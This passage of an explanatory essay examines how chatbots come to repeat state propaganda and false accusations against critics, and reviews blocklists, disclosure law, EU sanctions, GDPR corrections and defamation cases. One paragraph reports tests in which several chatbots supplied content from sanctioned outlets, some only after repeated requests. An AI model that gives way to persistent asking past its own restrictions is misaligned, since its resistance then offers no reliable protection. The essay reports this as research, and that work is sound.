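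That group includes Xinhua, but also Al Jazeera and, under the 2025 classification, Radio Free Asia. A developer who deleted the whole group would lose Xinhua's denials that Uyghurs were detained, but also Radio Free Asia's reporting on the detentions and Al Jazeera's defence of the six journalists whom the Israeli army called militants. The army's accusation would remain, because a database of media outlets does not include armies or ministries.

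The database measures a government's power over an outlet, and an outlet can report accurately under that power, at least for a time. These entries therefore don't show that the database is wrong, but it would be a mistake to treat its categories as a list of propagandists. Dating the labels would also help, since Radio Free Asia's parent agency counted as independent before 2025. Li and colleagues plan to apply the historical labels to older pages.

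Other lists also reflect political positions. The blocklist that Tonneau and colleagues tested drew partly on EUvsDisinfo, a project of the EU's diplomatic service, and partly on Wikipedia. Tilde removed outlets sanctioned by the EU, which supports Ukraine in the war those outlets cover. *TildeOpen LLM* presents the removal as a legal duty rather than an editorial choice. That is debatable, because the rules it cites ban broadcasting and distribution, and training a model is not clearly either. Outlets can challenge the sanctions in court, which is an advantage over most private lists. RT's French channel did so, and the EU's General Court upheld the ban in July 2022.

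Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, warn that the methods developers use to make models safe can also be used for censorship. Chinese companies use keyword lists to remove text that might incite "the subversion of state power", and the *People's Daily* has built a training collection of approved content. By this standard, Tilde's topic filter is more troubling than its list of websites, because it removed whole subjects from the Russian text based on what most people write about them, which from the outside looks much like censorship.

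Tilde can reasonably answer that it was trying to offset a censor's work, published its reasons, and left the same subjects in 33 other languages. Refusing to filter would not have been neutral either, since the Russian state had already decided what its citizens could safely write. Chinese companies did not need Tilde's example. But Tilde's defence depends on openness, because a user can't tell from a model's answers whether its developer removed the Pravda network or the people who expose it. Developers could publish their lists with a reason and a date for each entry, and let outlets appeal. Ball and Hackemann also want competition between models and better auditing, so that no single developer's choices go unchecked. Competition helps readers who compare several chatbots, but an official who looks up an asylum seeker may consult only one.

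## Disclosure, correction and legal remedies

Developers decide which sources their chatbots rely on, and a journalist described as a foreign agent in a chatbot's answers has no say in that decision. But some legal rules let her demand a correction or sue. Others require a government's contractors or AI developers to disclose what they have done, or ban particular news outlets. Legislators wrote most of these rules for newspapers, broadcasters and databases, and courts and regulators are still deciding how they apply to answers a chatbot generates on request.

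### What American filings make public

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), a 1938 US law, lets people spread a foreign government's message as long as they disclose whom they work for. Anyone who does political or publicity work for a foreign government in the United States must register with the Justice Department, file contracts, records of payments and copies of what they distribute, and label the material. The Quincy Institute, the think tank behind Responsible Statecraft, used these filings, procurement records and interviews to work out that Israel had spent over $100 million on influence in the United States since 2023. The Washington Examiner reports that Clock Tower X's contract, disclosed in the filings, covered "monthly search engine optimization campaigns" as well as content for chatbots.

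The register is less useful to someone under attack. A firm can register before it has decided where to publish. Piro's registration in June 2026 mentioned websites and short-form video platforms, but according to The Jerusalem Post, Piro had not yet decided which ones. The law doesn't cover a web design company in Crimea or a ministry's press office in its own capital, because neither works in the United States. It also gives people attacked in the material no right of reply.

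The disclosure notice can easily be lost before it reaches a model. On a FactSignal page that Clock Tower X (2026) filed in March, the notice naming the firm and the State of Israel is at the bottom, among the footnotes and menu links. If someone asks about a reporter in Gaza, a retrieval system will probably select a paragraph about reporters, and the model may never receive the notice. The notice may also be missing from training data, because programs that clean web pages try to remove footers. Some chatbots did tell Drop Site about Paxpoint's Israeli connection, but Drop Site had asked about the Paxpoint site itself.

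A notice in the first sentence of each article would be more likely to reach the model. Without waiting for a change in the law, developers could check the sites they retrieve against the public register and tell the model who paid for each one.

### Training-data summaries in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, following the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary lists the crawlers the developer used, when they collected pages, and the large public datasets used. Developers also list the web domains from which they scraped the most text, normally the top 10%. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever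 is lower.

If a crawler collected pages from 10 million domains, a large developer would have to list a million of them and a small one only 1,000. Most websites have few pages, so the large developer's list would almost certainly include the big state news agencies and might include a front site with a few hundred articles. The small developer's list would probably include only the largest outlets.

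The journalist could not tell from either list whether the model had learned anything about her. The lists contain domains rather than articles, and they would not identify official text on ordinary websites, where most of the matching Chinese text in CulturaX was found. The names of public datasets might help her more, because a researcher can search an open dataset for her name. But the researcher couldn't see which pages the developer later filtered out.

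### EU sanctions on Russian outlets

Since March 2022, EU sanctions have also banned anyone from broadcasting the content of listed Russian outlets, or helping others broadcast it, by any means. *Defending Democracy*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, counts 32 outlets, including the agency RIA Novosti and the newspaper *Izvestia*, but notes that the state agency TASS remains accessible. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) justifies the ban by citing the outlets' support for the invasion of Ukraine and the Russian leadership's control over them. The ban applies to everything from a listed outlet such as RT, whether or not it is accurate, and does not cover false claims published by unlisted outlets such as TASS.

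It is unsettled whether a chatbot that summarises an article "broadcasts" it. ISD points out that Google had to restrict search results from state-affiliated outlets after the invasion, and a chatbot that reproduces an article does more for the outlet than a link does. But a chatbot's answer goes only to the person who asked for it, and may mention the article only to refute it. When the Commission applied the ban to search engines and social media, it accepted that other media could quote RT to inform their readers, but not as a way around the ban. By that standard, a chatbot could report that RT had accused someone, but could not supply the article on demand.

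In June and August 2026, Reporters Without Borders asked chatbots for material from sanctioned outlets. The Insider, a Russian investigative news site, reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok provided summaries, links and verbatim excerpts, and did not consistently mention the sanctions. Gemini and Mistral's Vibe resisted at first but provided the material after repeated requests. Only Meta AI refused, which suggests that complying with the sanctions is technically possible. The testers asked for sanctioned content directly, so the results don't show how often such content affects answers to a question about a critic, such as "Who is she?"

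Even strict enforcement would miss copies. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) describes how banned material stays available through that network. A chatbot that refused to discuss anything from RT also could not tell an exile what RT was saying about her.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, may help researchers more than it helps individuals. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that, from January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce risks to civic discourse and media pluralism, undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Researchers could use the data to study how ChatGPT describes governments' critics. It is unclear how far these duties extend to answers that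 ChatGPT gives without searching the web.

### Asking for a correction

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and lets people ask a company to correct or erase it. The best-known complaint about a chatbot concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. noyb (2025), a privacy group in Vienna, asked Norway's regulator in March 2025 to order OpenAI to delete the statement and adjust its model. The Irish regulator has since taken the lead, and noyb still listed the case as pending 20 months after filing it.

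ChatGPT had stopped repeating the false murder story by the time of the complaint. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that noyb attributes the change to the chatbot's web access, so the falsehood could return when ChatGPT answers without searching. The article also mentions a court reporter whom ChatGPT falsely called a criminal after confusing him with the cases he had covered. Journalists and activists who document crimes are especially exposed to this error, whether or not a government is hostile to them.

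Regulators have achieved little so far. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up their record as "one fine, zero survivors". In March 2026, a court in Rome annulled Italy's €15 million fine against OpenAI. According to *Establish, Then Escape?*, a legal commentary that disputes the ruling, the court held that Italy's regulator lost its authority over the case once OpenAI's Irish establishment was recognised.

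People also find it hard to learn what a model was trained on. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) concerns someone who asked OpenAI in June 2023 for the personal data it had used in training. OpenAI eventually replied that it does not index its training data by person but can search for a specific identifier, such as an email address. It found no instance of the complainant's address and promised to filter their verified data from future training. The case ended in May 2025. Such a search would rarely find newspaper articles that smear someone, because they seldom include the person's email address.

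The fullest account of how OpenAI handles corrections comes from Canada. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) reports that the company did not give people an adequate way to correct what GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now retired, said about them. OpenAI described several remedies to the investigators, and they would affect a falsely accused journalist very differently:

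| Remedy | Likely effect for the journalist |
|---|---|
| Train the model further on the correct fact | Removes the accusation if it works, which OpenAI can't guarantee |
| Block her name | Removes the accusation, but also her work |
| Prompt the model to search the web when someone asks about her | Replaces the old answer with one based on what the search finds, possibly the ministry's own page |
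| Block one detail about a public figure | Removes the accusation and leaves the rest |

OpenAI argued that web search effectively deals with the risk of inaccurate answers, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada accepted the company's newer measures as adequate. That is reasonable when a model invents a murder accusation that no web page supports, but much less so when a government has published an accusation on hundreds of pages. The Office also notes that OpenAI corrects or blocks information only when it can verify that the information is about the person asking, which is difficult if that person has a common name.

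OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 76,626 correction requests worldwide in 2024, of which the company completed 75,560 (about 99%) at least in part. The figures don't separate false answers from routine changes to users' accounts, so they don't show how often OpenAI corrects false answers. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) promises only to consider requests in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models".

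### Suing over an answer

German courts have gone furthest in holding companies responsible for what their systems generate. In May 2026, a Munich court issued an interim injunction against Google, whose AI Overview had falsely described a publishing house as running subscription scams. Search engines in Germany are normally liable for other people's pages only after someone notifies them of an obvious violation. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that the court treated the overview as Google's own statement because it combined its sources into claims that none of the cited pages contained. The court also rejected the argument that users should have checked the links. Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that the ruling is not final and that Google said it would appeal.

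The reasoning would apply to a chatbot that invented a charge against a journalist, and perhaps to one that turned "the ministry calls her an extremist" into "she is an extremist". It applies less well to one that correctly reports the ministry's accusation, or copies it from a newspaper that stated it as fact.

The American case closest to a false official designation involves Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota. The company claims that Google's AI Overview wrongly said the state's attorney general had sued it, according to a summary by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that customers cancelled contracts and that the company tried Google's correction tools without success before it sued. The company is seeking more than $100 million. In January 2026, a federal court sent the case back to the Minnesota state courts.

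Early US lawsuits have often failed because the chatbot carried a disclaimer or the plaintiff couldn't prove harm, according to Benesch's *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026). But in July 2026 a Delaware judge allowed a suit against Google by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck to proceed. Starbuck alleges that Google's Bard chatbot falsely accused him of sexual assault. The judge left the novel questions for later (Claims Journal, 2026), so the decision doesn't establish that Google is liable.

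Wolf River can point to cancelled contracts as evidence of harm, but a freelance journalist may never learn that an editor turned her down after asking a chatbot about her, and she probably can't afford a lawyer.

### What a targeted person can do

She can start by asking several chatbots about herself in her own language, English and the language of the country where she lives. Answers vary with language and wording, so she should try both "Who is she?" and the question someone who had heard the rumour would ask. She should ideally use an account with no stored history, and repeat the questions with web search off to see whether the accusation depends on a retrieved page. She should save links to the conversations, because OpenAI asks for them with removal requests.

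A page that a chatbot retrieves may be easier to correct than the chatbot itself. A state newspaper won't retract a smear, but an independent newspaper that left out the word "alleged" might put it back. On Wikipedia, giving full reasons for a deletion seems to help, as it did for Kamel Jendoubi.

Publishing a sourced record is the remedy with the best evidence, though all of that evidence is indirect. The page should state who accused the critic, how she replied and what any court decided, with links to the documents. It must also be open to web crawlers. Models did better on false stories that fact-checkers had debunked, and a single page by Thomas Germain quickly changed several chatbots' answers. In OpenAI's tests of short biographies, cited by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, GPT-5-Thinking had an error rate of 3.7% without web access and 1.0% with it. Those tests used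 notable people, who have plenty of reliable text about them online.

Models tend to give less weight to private people than to governments, so a critic's page correcting the record should have more influence if a newspaper or fact-checking group publishes its own account. Copying the page to a dozen websites might also work, since repetition affects what models say, but government contractors use the same tactic, and readers could trust her less for it. If no chatbot repeats the accusation, a rebuttal could spread it, so an ordinary biography that doesn't mention it may be wiser.

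When she asks a developer for a correction, she should specify the one false detail she wants removed and say that she doesn't want her name blocked. A ruling in her favour from an independent court would help. There are no published success rates for such requests, and Wolf River's experience is discouraging.

She can also report the websites behind the accusation. Copilot stopped quoting the Pravda sites, but it is unknown whether one person's report could prompt such a change.

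### When an official asks for a correction

A minister can use the same procedure to hide a true report about his property. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* gives some protection, because the company considers the public interest and is more likely to keep information about a person's public role. But OpenAI judges accuracy from what the requester sends and "cannot independently investigate disputed facts". It also gives weight to court decisions, so a minister whose government controls the courts could obtain a judgment that the report was false and attach it to the request. The same courts could convict the journalist who wrote the report, which would make the accusation against her harder to remove.

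Blocking a single detail is the best remedy for the journalist, but it is also the most useful one for the minister. Users would notice if ChatGPT refused to discuss the minister at all, but most would not notice if it described his career and left out the property.

Stronger liability could lead AI companies to remove more true claims about officials, because a company risks a lawsuit if it keeps a disputed claim about a wealthy official but very little if it removes a true one. OpenAI could reduce this risk by publishing how many removal requests come from officials and by notifying publishers when their reports are disputed, so they can defend them.

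Adding information is often better than deleting it. When a chatbot repeats a ministry's accusation against a journalist, it can include her denial, and when it repeats her report on a minister's property, it can include his. Deletion is still the right remedy when a chatbot reveals someone's home address or invents a murder accusation.
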